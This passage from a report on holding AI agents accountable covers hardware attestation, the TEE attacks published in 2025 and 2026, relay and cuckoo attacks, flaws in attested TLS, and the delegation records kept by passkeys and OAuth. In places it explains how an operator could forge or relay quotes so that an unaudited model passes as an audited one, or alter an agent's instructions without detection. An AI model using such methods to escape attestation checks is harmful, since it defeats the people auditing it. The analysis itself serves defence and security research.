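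The operator could record the state of the random number generator or have the model always choose the most probable token. But rounding can still make the results differ. Computers store most fractions and very large numbers approximately, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

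GPUs split long sums among many small processors, and the order in which the numbers are added can depend on the hardware and software. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens have almost equal probabilities, that difference can decide which one the model picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the text may be completely different.

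According to Sokolov, an auditor could reproduce an output only if the attested state included the settings for choosing tokens and the starting state of the random number generator. The auditor would also need the same numerical software and hardware behaviour. Few operators are likely to preserve all of this for every action, so they need to bind the output to the quote when the agent acts. If an auditor later gets a different output, that doesn't prove the original record is false.

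### Which program asked for the signature

On a laptop, the agent shares the machine with its user's other programs. These programs reach the TPM through the operating system, and neither a quote nor an ordinary signature reliably identifies the program that requested it. The operating system may be able to identify the process that sent the request, but Ganesan notes that most desktop systems cannot attest this to an outsider.

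The Agent Authenticator would check which programs it launched and, where the operating system supports this, their code signatures. Ganesan relies on these checks to stop malware running with the user's privileges, but concedes that they are weaker on systems that can't reliably trace which process started another.

A valid signature from a laptop doesn't show whether a developer with administrator rights, the agent, or sufficiently powerful malware used the key. The problem is smaller for actions that the developer separately approves with a passkey.

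The risk is also smaller in a confidential virtual machine that contains only the agent's measured software, because no unrelated program can request a signature there. Ganesan suggests that future work could isolate agents on laptops in a similar way, by running each one in a small virtual machine with its own attestation.

### Runtime, model and person

The table below applies only if the quote is valid and fresh and the hardware's attestation key is still secret. Attackers have obtained attestation keys from some products.

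| Subject | Proved | Proved only under conditions | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime | The selected registers held particular values when the hardware signed | Which runtime loaded, if the measurements reach it and the verifier knows its approved hash; which output it produced, if trusted, measured code put the output's hash in the quote | Whether text misled the agent; whether its actions were safe; on most desktop systems, which process requested a signature |
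| Model | Nothing by default | Which weights loaded, if measured software hashes the file and uses that same file; which GPU was attached, if the quote includes the GPU's report | Which model a hosted service used, unless the service provides its own attestation; whether the output was correct |
| Person | Nothing | Which chip signed, if the attestation scheme allows identification; who owned it, if reliable outside records connect the chip to an owner | Who gave the agent its instructions; who approved the action; who is legally responsible |

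## Published breaks of attestation hardware

A verifier who accepts a quote assumes that nobody has copied the attestation key and that the hardware signed the measurements it really took. Since 2025, researchers have shown that both assumptions can fail on Intel and AMD server processors, in some cases on fully updated machines.

### Encryption that repeats itself

An enclave's encrypted data sits mostly in memory chips outside the processor. On current servers, the encrypted result depends on only three things:

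ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

While the key stays the same, writing the same data to the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Suppose an enclave writes "yes" or "no" to one address a thousand times. Someone watching the memory sees only two different ciphertexts, and if they work out what one means, they can read all thousand answers.

Old ciphertext also stays valid, so if the memory returns an earlier value, the processor decrypts it correctly and can't tell that it is out of date. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates.

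According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), Intel's older SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because it varied the encryption with every write. But it protected at most 512 megabytes, and server versions had to protect up to a terabyte. Intel has discontinued the older version, partly for performance reasons. A proper fix requires a redesigned encryption engine inside the processor, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for one in 2026.

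### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company published an attack that extracted attestation keys from Intel servers. *TEE.fail* describes the servers as fully trusted and reports that Intel's own verification rated them "up to date".

The attacker needs control of the server's operating system and physical access to the server, to place a device between the processor and its memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000, a figure that Chuang and colleagues trace to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues. At the lower price, a hobbyist could carry out a physical attack, although companies that relied on enclaves had often argued that only a well-funded laboratory could.

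The stolen key, which Intel certifies for each machine, authenticates the machine's other attestation keys. With it, the researchers could sign any SGX or TDX quote on any computer, without an enclave. An operator could use such a key to falsely claim that an agent had run an audited runtime and model.

The results for AMD were less severe. The researchers took a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, even with AMD's newest memory protection switched on, but they did not take AMD's attestation key. AMD's processors sign reports in a separate security processor, whereas Intel's enclaves hold the attestation key in main memory. The AMD result still matters for agents because Ganesan's highest assurance level, AL3, relies on an enclave to hold the agent's login keys, and a thief who copied one could log in as the agent.

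TEE.fail also undermined attestation for Nvidia's GPUs. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that Nvidia's confidential computing relies on the CPU's confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor. Chuang and colleagues ran a language model application without any enclave protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation, and they didn't need to break the GPU to do it. Omega, which links the CPU's and GPU's reports, also depends on the virtual machine's report, since anyone who could forge that report could name any GPU in it.

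The researchers then tested services that people were using, including BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum blockchain's infrastructure that handles millions of dollars each month. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of other users without detection. The attacker in this case runs the machine and is the person the quote is supposed to guard against. An agent's operator is in the same position when a quote is used as evidence against them.

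There was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside a laboratory, The Hacker News (2025) reported when the research came out.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and DDRop

Two related attacks appeared a few weeks before TEE.fail, and a fourth followed in September 2026. All four require physical access to the server.

| Attack | What failed | Products | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Secrecy of the attestation key | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 |
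| Battering RAM (2025) | Secrecy and integrity of protected memory | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Secrecy of Intel's attestation keys, and of a program's keys on AMD | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop (2026) | Freshness of protected memory and, on TDX, the truth of the launch measurement | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Under $200 |

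WireTap and TEE.fail came from the same universities and had similar results. WireTap worked only with DDR4, an older generation of memory, and TEE.fail extended the attack to DDR5, which current servers use. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that a stolen key would let any hacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

Battering RAM interferes with memory rather than only observing it. The team behind it, from KU Leuven and two British universities, had already broken AMD's protections in 2024 with BadRAM, which needed only $10 of equipment. AMD responded by adding a check at start-up. Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that Battering RAM passes this check because the device behaves normally until the server is running.

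DDRop makes the memory discard selected updates, so the processor keeps using old data. It was the first attack of its kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The researchers started their own virtual machine and replaced its launch measurement with that of a trusted one. Intel's hardware then signed a valid quote containing the false measurement. Intel's optional stronger memory protection mode doesn't prevent this forgery.

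DDRop therefore lets an attacker produce a false quote without stealing a key. The certificates, signature and nonce are all genuine, so the verifier cannot detect that the quote is false.

### Attacks on AMD servers through software

Several breaks in 2026 exploited mistakes in how AMD's processors start up or protect their secrets. These breaks were not caused by repeated ciphertext and required no device on the memory bus.

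Tom's Hardware reported that Fabricked, an attack disclosed in April by researchers at ETH Zurich, let a malicious host read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. The attack succeeded every time. AMD released a fix, but members of the same team then found a separate flaw, Mior, that can be exploited despite the fix. The researchers' own page, XCA's *Mior* (2026), describes an attack that leaves important memory protections switched off after the server starts, which lets the host forge valid attestation reports.

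Mior requires control of the hypervisor (the software that runs a server's virtual machines), the BIOS and a device such as a graphics card. The researchers tested it on one current EPYC processor and think two earlier generations may be vulnerable. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported that AMD listed security firmware dated 12 August and planned to give server makers the full platform update in December. Customers have to get that update from the server makers. Skyfall, published in the same week, reads secrets from virtual machines but does not forge attestation reports.

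Shen and Qin went further on EPYC Milan, the first AMD generation with SEV-SNP. They extracted the secret from which the chip derives all its attestation keys, using software alone. AMD had designed those keys to survive a break in old firmware. In simplified form, the chip starts from a secret root and hashes it a number of times that depends on the firmware's security version v:

seed for version v = root hashed (255 − v) times

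Version 10 uses a seed hashed 245 times, and version 11 uses one hashed 244 times. Hashing version 11's seed once more gives version 10's seed, but nobody can reverse the hash to go from 10 to 11. An attacker who breaks version 10 therefore can't sign as version 11, and verifiers can require the newer version.

The design fails if an attacker obtains the root, because they can derive every version's seed from it. Shen and Qin could forge a report for any firmware version, including versions AMD had not yet released. They reported one flaw to AMD on 6 January and another on 8 April. AMD acknowledged the first, asked them to keep it secret until 12 May and issued a security brief. Most of the remedies Shen and Qin recommend would change the chip's circuits or permanent start-up code, so they would protect only future processors.

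An earlier flaw, EntrySign (2025), let attackers load their own microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor runs programs. AMD signs its microcode updates, but the processor's signature check was too weak to reject forgeries. AMD fixed the flaw with an update that raised the security version number, so a verifier can tell whether a machine is patched.

### TPMs

Attackers have also taken keys from TPMs, which matter more for an agent on a laptop. Many laptops have a firmware TPM, which is software that runs in a protected part of the processor instead of on a separate chip. In 2019, Daniel Moghimi and colleagues disclosed TPM-Fail, an attack that recovered signing keys from Intel's firmware TPM and from a separate chip by STMicroelectronics. It worked because the time each TPM took to sign revealed information about its key. Sakurai notes that the attack required no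 physical access. Both manufacturers released fixes.

Researchers later broke AMD's firmware TPM on consumer processors by disturbing the processor's power supply, which usually requires opening the computer. Having to open it is a significant obstacle for a thief but not for the owner.

More flaws came to light in 2026 in reference code that the Trusted Computing Group provides to TPM makers. The flaws could let an attacker read data stored in the TPM, according to Club386's *AMD just confirmed its CPUs have a TPM vulnerability*. TechSpot reported that updates for AMD's processors had been available for months before AMD published its bulletin, and that users only had to install them.

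A verifier can use the firmware version in a TPM quote to reject machines that haven't installed such an update. But a key that leaked before the update remains compromised, so the owner would also need a new key and a certificate for it.

### What Intel and AMD promise

Neither Intel nor AMD treats the attacks on the memory bus as a product failure. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the research applies to three generations of its Xeon server processors but repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update could not change the encryption engine in its current processors.

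Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. Companies do advertise confidential computing as a way to keep data private from the cloud provider, which has physical access to its own servers. But according to the technical documents, confidential computing is designed to keep out only the provider's software and administrators, and it relies on the provider to guard the building.

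In practice, both companies apply this boundary less strictly than their notices suggest. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack that AMD fixed with updates in December 2025, even though it falls outside the company's threat model. Both companies also fix ordinary software flaws, including high-severity TDX firmware flaws that Intel (2026) announced in August. They generally seem to fix what an update can fix, whether or not the attack is in scope, but no update can fix the memory encryption.

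A service that relies on quotes therefore has to plan for a permanent weakness, even on machines that pass as "up to date".

### False quotes and deniable ones

Attestation is supposed to expose a company that secretly replaces its agent's audited model with a cheaper one. But a company that has extracted its server's key can run the cheaper model and sign the measurements of the audited one. A harmful release would then be both "authorised" and "attested" in Sokolov's terms, and a reviewer would have less reason to investigate than if there were no quote.

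The opposite problem is that a company can disown a genuine quote. Suppose the quote shows that the company's server was running a modified runtime when the harmful release went out. The company can reply that someone stole the key and forged the quote, and cite published research showing that this is possible. *Vouchsafe* (2026), a proposal for a general identity system, acknowledges that after a private key leaks, the system can't distinguish the owner's statements from the thief's. The same is true of any signature with no other evidence to support it.

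The denial's credibility depends partly on what the verifier recorded. If the verifier checked only that a genuine Intel chip had signed the quote, a key stolen from any vulnerable server could have produced it. If it recorded which chip signed, the company has to explain how a thief got the key from that particular machine. Sakurai points out that the manufacturer's certificate ties even a stolen key to the chip it came from. Attestation schemes that hide the chip's identity for privacy lack this protection.

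The registry's own log and a mandate that the developer signed with a passkey on a phone also limit the damage, because neither depends on the server's attestation key. A company that disowns the quote would still have to account for both.

### Revocation and older quotes

After a break, a chip maker can revoke the certificate of a single chip or stop endorsing a vulnerable firmware version. In the second case, verifiers that fetch the maker's current data will reject quotes from every machine still running that version until its operator installs the update.

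Revocation also affects quotes signed before the break became known. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes running a software audit inside an enclave and reusing the signed result for later deployments. If the maker revokes the firmware version under which the enclave signed, the result fails verification and someone has to repeat the audit on an updated machine, which anyone with the materials can do. But an agent publishes a particular release only once, so nobody can repeat the event on patched hardware to get a new quote.

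A reviewer might instead accept quotes that the hardware signed before the revocation. This requires a reliable date for each quote. The clock value inside the quote is not reliable, because a thief with the key can sign any value. A nonce sets the earliest date the quote could have been signed, and a receipt from a transparency log sets the latest.

Even a quote whose date is certain may be forged, since an attacker may have known of the flaw before the public did. Shen and Qin's first flaw stayed under embargo for about four months, and it built on a weakness that AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021. Trusting every quote from before May 2026 may therefore let in some forgeries, but rejecting them all will discard much genuine evidence.

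Operators can also gain from revocation. In Vouchsafe, the owner of a compromised key can "burn" the identity, which cancels everything it ever signed. This stops a thief from using the identity, but it would also let an owner disown an embarrassing statement. The chip maker decides what to revoke for attestation keys, but an operator could leak its own key, report it stolen and ask the chip maker to cancel everything the key signed.

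Revoking a firmware version does little against attacks like TEE.fail because there is no fixed version to replace it. The maker can revoke only the chips it knows are compromised, and an operator who has extracted a key to forge quotes has no reason to report it.

### Guarded data centres

Defenders of enclaves reply that most of these attacks require tampering with the server. Sakurai argues that a well-guarded data centre is an indirect but effective defence, because a memory-bus attack requires physical access to the machine. According to Chuang and colleagues, some blockchain projects responded to TEE.fail by admitting only processors known to be in secure locations.

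The reply is good when the threat is an outside thief, but De Meulemeester and colleagues list ways around the guards, including dishonest technicians, parts altered during delivery and access compelled by a government. These are serious risks for a bank or a dissident, but they are much less likely to explain a false quote about one software package. Guards do not stop software attacks by the host, such as Fabricked and Mior, but those too require far more control over the server than a cloud customer normally has.

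Accountability depends mainly on who controls the hardware. If a developer rents a confidential virtual machine from a large cloud provider, the developer can't attach a device to the server or replace its BIOS, and the provider has little reason to help falsify a quote. The quote is then fairly strong evidence against the developer, as long as the verifier can tell that the machine is in the provider's data centre. For this purpose, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes signed statements of who owns a machine.

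Physical security does not protect a machine from an operator who owns it. A developer who runs an agent on a home computer has unlimited time alone with the machine. An AI company that runs its agents in its own data centre may have excellent locks and cameras to keep strangers out, but it could still let its own engineers in to forge the evidence about itself.

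## Relayed and copied attestation

A company can mislead a verifier with a genuine quote from a different machine. Suppose the company runs its coding agent with an unaudited model on a production server, and also has a demonstration server with the audited model. The package registry sends a nonce, and the company answers with a quote from the demonstration server. The signature, certificates, nonce and measurements are all correct, and nobody has stolen a key. But the quote doesn't show that the machine it describes published the package.

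*Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) calls this a relay. In a replay, by contrast, someone presents an old quote from the same machine. A fresh nonce prevents replays but not relays, because the demonstration server can sign the new nonce too.

Binding the agent's output to the quote prevents a relay only if measured code supplies the output's hash, as in Proof-of-Guardrail. Otherwise the company could have the demonstration server sign the hash of a release that the production server prepared.

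### The cuckoo attack

In *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform*, Parno (2008) described a relay attack that he called a cuckoo attack. In his example, Alice wants to know whether her PC is infected, and she has a trustworthy phone that can check a TPM quote. Malware on the PC forwards the phone's requests to a TPM in the attacker's own computer, which has loaded approved software. The phone accepts the quote, and Alice types her password into the infected PC.

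The attack works because the manufacturer's certificate shows only that a key belongs to some genuine TPM. Parno wrote out the user's reasoning as six logical rules and found the flaw in one of them: if a computer reports that a particular TPM is inside it, the user has to believe the report. When malware reports the attacker's TPM, the rules imply that Alice's PC is both trusted and untrusted. One way to remove the contradiction is to replace that rule:

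a trusted person says that TPM *t* is in computer *c* → TPM *t* is in computer *c*

For example, the manufacturer could print a hash of the computer's identity on the case as a barcode, and Alice could photograph it with her phone.

Parno also considered using timing to detect a relay, since a message takes longer to reach a distant TPM than a local one. But TPMs took half a second or more to identify themselves, and that time varied enough to hide the extra delay. Light could circle the Earth about four times while an average TPM computed one signature. Rezabek and colleagues recently measured about 0.55 seconds for a quote from a hardware TPM, so a relay would still be hard to notice.

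Parno was not satisfied with any of the solutions that worked with existing hardware and left the problem open. The problem is even harder when the quote is evidence against the machine's operator. Alice wanted to find the right TPM and could look at the case of her own PC, but a dishonest operator wants the verifier to accept the wrong TPM, and the registry can't inspect the case of the operator's machine.

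### Connections that end on the wrong machine

If the registry could be sure that its connection ended inside the attested machine, a quote from another machine would be useless. Most encrypted internet connections use Transport Layer Security (TLS). The server presents a certificate for its domain name and proves that it holds the matching private key, and the two sides agree on a secret that encrypts their traffic. Attested TLS adds a quote so that the client can also check the server's software.

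Some designs replace the certificate with the quote. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) analysed two of these designs, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft IETF standard. A client could tell that the server ran approved software but not whose server it was, so an attacker could divert the connection to a different server.

Researchers disagree about what a diversion requires. In Sardar's definition, the attacker has an attestation key from any one machine in the world and sends the client to that compromised machine. Sakurai also counts a connection that ends at another genuine enclave with identical measurements, which requires no stolen key. Sakurai considers this harmless unless the attacker can physically tamper with that machine, since the same approved program receives the data. That is reasonable for privacy but not for accountability, because two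 companies can run identical agents and the client could then record the wrong company as responsible.

Relays are possible in attested TLS too. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) describe seven ways to bind a quote to a connection during setup. They modelled all seven in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol, and every one failed. Some put only the client's nonce in the quote, so a relay needs no secret. Others add the server's public key, which protects the client only if nobody but the server has the private key.

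One affected product was Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in confidential virtual machines. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as vulnerable on both AMD and Intel hardware. An attacker who extracted the connection's temporary private key could relay or divert the connection, because the attestation quote covered that key but not the connection. As of March, the record listed no known exploitation.

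How serious this flaw is depends on how easily the temporary key can leak. Sakurai assumes that only a physical attack would expose it. Sardar and colleagues add predictable random numbers, faulty software and malicious provisioning, in which someone loads a key that they have already copied. Malicious provisioning is the most worrying of these if the operator is the suspect, because an operator who supplied the key does not need to steal it. In slides for an IETF meeting in July, Sardar (2026) says that for AI agents, the binding gives no protection if anyone other than the agent can access the key.

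Sardar and colleagues consider attested TLS one of the weakest parts of confidential computing, partly because the flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for Fabricked. This comparison is weak evidence because TEE.fail has no score. The response from developers is more persuasive. In July, the Confidential Computing Consortium's implementation was archived and a vulnerable draft standard was withdrawn. Privasys, another developer, abandoned the approach in September. According to Sardar and colleagues, implementations by Edgeless Systems and Meta remained vulnerable.

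The proposed remedy is to request the quote after the connection is established and to include in it a value that both ends derive from the connection's secret. If someone sits between the client and the genuine machine, there are two connections with different secrets, so the value in the quote doesn't match the client's. As of April, Sardar knew of no attacks on this method, though researchers were still working on a formal proof. Like the hash of an output, the value has to come from measured code.

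The ProVerif analysis covers only clients that check a server. An agent that publishes a package is usually the client, so the registry would have to check the agent. Sardar and colleagues make no claims about that case.

### Copied receiving state

An attacker can also copy the secret that an attested program uses to receive messages. The program stays in its enclave and its hardware still signs genuine quotes, but the attacker can use the copied secret elsewhere to read what clients send.

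*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the result an endpoint-substitution relay. The client sends a confidential request to a substitute, which reads it and passes it on to the genuine service. The client gets the correct answer and no sign that anything is wrong. Whoever controls the substitute could also change an instruction before passing it on. The agent would then carry out an order its customer never gave, and both its quote and its action record would look correct.

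Gu and colleagues compared 13 existing designs. In six, the quote endorses the service's certificate key, so an attacker who steals that key can pass both the certificate check and the attestation check for as long as the service keeps using it. Another six, including Apple's Private Cloud Compute, renew the endorsed secret periodically. Only the remaining design ties the secret to a single connection.

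Their own system, TLSLatch, also uses a new secret for every connection. In a full TLS handshake, each side creates a temporary key pair and sends the other its public key. TLSLatch puts this value in the server's quote:

hash(server role, key type, server's temporary public key)

The client calculates the same hash from the public key it received and holds back its data until it has verified a matching quote. Someone who stole the service's certificate key could still impersonate the service in an ordinary connection, but they couldn't obtain a matching quote for their own temporary key.

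TLSLatch handled one-kilobyte requests in 57% to 66% less time than an existing system that wraps one encrypted connection inside another. Gu and colleagues tested it on a server with a Hygon processor, a Chinese design with its own form of confidential virtual machine. TLSLatch can also attest both ends of a connection, which an agent acting as a client would need.

The security argument assumes that the operating system and TLS software inside the virtual machine are trustworthy. It also covers only an attacker who has the certificate key. If the attacker controls an enclave that the client's policy accepts, the substitution can still succeed, so the client needs a way to tell whose enclave it has reached.

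### Keys that cannot leave the chip

A thief who loses access to a machine can't use a private key that stays inside its TPM. But whoever controls the machine can have the TPM sign, even for a program running elsewhere.

The safeguards in the identity proposals don't prevent several machines from using one chip. Ganesan's counter can reveal a cloned key, but if the machines all send their requests to the same chip, there is only one counter and it rises normally. Drake's registry would limit the operator to one identity per chip, but the machines could share that identity.

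*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) therefore restricts access to the key so that only one background program can request quotes from the TPM. Linux access rules enforce the restriction, and the machine measures those rules at boot so that the verifier can detect a change. To expose a relay, the background program's enclave and the enclave that serves the application each derive a key from the processor's identity. The two keys match only if both enclaves are on the same machine and have the same software signer.

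Sasaki and colleagues assume that an attacker can't alter the kernel or disable the access rules after boot. That assumption is easier to defend when a company is protecting its servers from outsiders than when a registry suspects the machine's owner.

### Virtual TPMs

A virtual TPM is software that gives a virtual machine the functions of a TPM. Its keys may not be exportable through the usual commands, but the software must store them as part of its state. Cloud platforms save this state when they pause a virtual machine and transfer it when they move the machine to another server. Rezabek and colleagues warn that a compromised host can undermine the isolation of an ordinary virtual TPM.

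Copies can also arise by accident. If a provider clones a snapshot that already contains an attestation key, both virtual machines share an identity. When they run the same software, a verifier can't tell which one signed a quote. Restoring a snapshot can cause a similar problem with temporary keys, because the virtual machine may generate the same random numbers again.

Rezabek and colleagues want providers to reject any new machine whose attestation key is already in use, and suggest a public registry where outsiders could check for duplicate keys. Running the virtual TPM inside protected memory makes its measurements more reliable but doesn't show which physical server produced them.

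### Vouching for the machine

Parno's revised rule needs somebody trustworthy to state which TPM is in which computer. Four recent schemes give a similar task to an organisation.

| Scheme | What the verifier learns | Whom it trusts besides the processor's maker | Processors | Published figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) | The virtual machine runs in a known provider's data centre | The provider, for its premises and TPM certificates, and the TPM itself | Intel TDX | 0.55 s for a hardware TPM quote, 0.3 s for a virtual one |
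| TEE Anchor | Which organisation manages the machine | That organisation | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Arm CCA (emulated) | About 5 ms added to verification |
| Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE) | Who owns the machine | Whoever signed the endorsement | Intel SGX and TDX | Five-year default lifetime |
| Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) | Which cloud provider the quote came from | That provider | AMD SEV-SNP | – |

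DCEA, a design by Rezabek and colleagues, combines a quote from the processor with one from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. It is meant to stop an operator from running a virtual machine at home and pairing its quote with a TPM quote from a reputable data centre. Many servers run identical software, so matching measurements in the two quotes don't show that both came from the same machine. The processor's quote therefore also includes a hash of the virtual TPM's public key. On a rented physical server, the hardware TPM also signs that public key, and the private key works only while the server runs the approved host software.

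Rezabek and colleagues report that the two quotes and the comparison take about 0.6 seconds in total. That fits a virtual TPM on Google's cloud, where the TPM's quote takes 0.3 seconds, the processor's 0.05 and the comparison 0.2. On their own physical server, the processor's quote took 1.1 seconds, so the total with a hardware TPM would be about 1.85 seconds, or less if the machine requests both quotes at once. Either delay is acceptable for publishing a package but would burden an agent that needed a new quote for every small action.

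TEE Anchor, by Sakurai, needs no TPM. The organisation signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier, and the verifier checks that the identifier matches the one in the quote or in the chip maker's certificate. This check added 5.2 milliseconds on TDX and 5.5 on SGX. These figures are not directly comparable with DCEA's because they cover only the verifier's extra check, while most of DCEA's time is spent producing quotes. Unlike TEE Anchor, DCEA can also provide evidence about the host's software.

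Intel's POE works much like TEE Anchor. The draft by Bronk and colleagues has either the owner, a cloud provider or a fleet manager sign the endorsement, rather than Intel, and recommends identifying the owner by a domain name. Intel's tool makes an endorsement valid for five years by default, so if a server is sold after two years, its endorsement could name the wrong owner for another three. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods, partly because the format has no built-in way to revoke an endorsement. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on Intel's developer forum, announced the first version of the tool, which extracts the machine identifiers.

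With VLEK, AMD derives a signing key from a secret that it keeps for each registered cloud provider. The provider loads this key onto a server, where it replaces the chip's own key for signing quotes. Sakurai, who describes the scheme, doubts that AMD's documentation allows organisations other than cloud providers to use VLEK.

TEE Anchor, POE and VLEK identify the organisation behind the machine that signed the quote. They don't establish that this machine is on the other end of the connection, and Sakurai relies on attested TLS for that. The company with two servers could pass an ownership check because it owns both, and the registry would then identify the company correctly but list the wrong model.

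### An organisation's name

An organisation's name is much more useful than a bare quote to the users who lost their files. If the company runs its own servers and has signed endorsements for them, the users may already have a party to sue. If it rents a confidential virtual machine, the endorsement will name the cloud provider, which neither wrote the agent's instructions nor approved the release. The users would have to ask the provider which customer rented the machine, and then ask that customer who was in charge of the agent.

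Privacy protections could hide even the provider's name. The certificates in DCEA can reveal the region where a machine runs, so Rezabek and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof that the provider is on an approved list. The verifier would learn that the machine was in an approved provider's data centre but not which provider's, so users would not know which company to ask.

A developer who runs an agent at home has no cloud provider to vouch for the machine. They could set up a certificate authority and sign an endorsement, but that would show only that whoever holds the signing key claims the machine. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that an outside certifier could vouch for privately owned hardware in tamper-evident enclosures. The certifier could record the owner's name during inspection, though someone else might be using the machine when the agent acts.

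## Whether the chain of delegation reaches a particular person

The person who instructed an agent may not own the machine it ran on. To find that person, an investigator has to follow the delegation chain from the agent that acted back to the first approval. In most of the proposals, somebody gives that approval on a phone, a laptop or a security key (a small plug-in device that holds passkeys).

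### What a fingerprint proves

W3C's *Web Authentication*, the standard behind passkeys, distinguishes user presence from user verification. Anyone can pass a test of user presence by interacting with the device, usually by touching it. User verification requires a PIN, a password or a biometric such as a fingerprint, which the device compares with what it has stored. The device's signed response has a separate flag for each.

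The device verifies the user locally, so the website receives a flag showing that verification succeeded, but not the fingerprint. W3C warns that the flag does not give the site "a concrete identification of the user". At most, the site can infer that the same user was present each time a passkey passed verification. That inference may be wrong if a family stores several people's fingerprints on one tablet or two colleagues know the same PIN.

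The device may store a display name with the passkey, but the account label it returns to the site must not contain personally identifying information. The site has to look up the user's name in its own records, if it has one on file. Some passkeys also exist on several devices, so the device that signs may not be the one where the user created the passkey. Ganesan recommends signing mandates with passkeys that stay on one device, which leaves an investigator with fewer devices to account for.

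A fingerprint on a developer's mandate shows that someone who could unlock the device approved the mandate. That person will usually be the developer, but their legal name has to come from another source.

### Identity checks at enrolment

An identity check usually links a key to a named person when the user registers it. A bank, for example, may ask a new customer to photograph a passport and then take a live picture of their face. The bank checks that the passport is genuine and that the faces match, then records that the key belongs to that customer. Linking any later signature to the customer depends on that record.

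Many services do little to check who their users are. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for users to authorise agents, in which the authorisation could refer to an email account, a stronger digital identity or an account within an organisation. These differ greatly in how well they identify a particular person.

| What the issuer checks | What a later signature can lead to | What can still go wrong |
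|---|---|---|
| Control of an email address | An inbox | The user may have invented the name |
| Employment records | A member of staff | Colleagues may share the account |
| A passport and a live face | A legal name and date of birth | The passport may be forged, or the person may hand over the device |
| That the applicant is human and has not enrolled before | No particular person | The person may lend or sell the credential |

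The check normally happens once. If the bank's customer adds her brother's fingerprint to her phone the next day, his approvals will carry her name. The bank could repeat the face check before every high-risk action, but customers would lose time and the bank would collect many more pictures of their faces.

The last row of the table describes a proof of personhood. An issuer confirms that someone is a real person and gives them one credential, which they can show to websites without revealing who they are. South and colleagues see a use for this in online spaces meant to exclude bots, since an agent could enter as the representative of a verified human.

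Like the biometric proof in *The Human Root of Trust*, this credential would not reveal anyone's name to the users who lost their files. A company also could not hold one, although a company is often the party those users would most like to sue.

### Subjects and actors

Once a person has approved a task, the agent needs tokens that other services will accept. The most established way to get them is OAuth token exchange, which the IETF standardized in 2020 as RFC 8693. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues describe how a program presents a token to an authorization server and receives a new one for the next service. The request can include a subject token, which represents the party the program is making the request for, and an actor token, which represents the party that will act.

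The actor token is optional. If the request contains only a subject token, the new token names only the user, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation. The service then can't tell that it is dealing with an agent, and the log makes it look as if the user did everything in person. If the request contains both tokens, the server can choose to issue a token that names both the user and the agent, which they call delegation.

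Under delegation, the token can also record earlier actors. Suppose a user's agent asks a booking agency's agent to contact an airline. The airline might receive a token with these fields, among others:

```
{
  "sub": "user-123",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agency-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "users-agent" }
  }
}
```

The top-level "sub" field identifies the user. The outer "act" field identifies the current actor, the agency's agent, and the "act" field nested inside it identifies the user's own agent, which acted earlier. A longer chain has more nested "act" fields.

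The airline may base its decision only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Jones and colleagues make the earlier actors "informational only", so under the standard the airline can't refuse a request because it distrusts the user's agent. The authorization server writes the history, and the earlier agents don't sign their own entries, so anyone who reads it later has to trust that server.

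A token is exchanged once, and the standard has no general way to cancel the new token if the old one is later cancelled. If the user revokes the first agent's permission, tokens further along the chain may keep working until they expire, which takes a minute in one of the standard's examples and an hour in another. Tokens can also identify the user by a pseudonym to protect privacy, so even a complete chain can begin with a name that only the user's login provider can match to the user.

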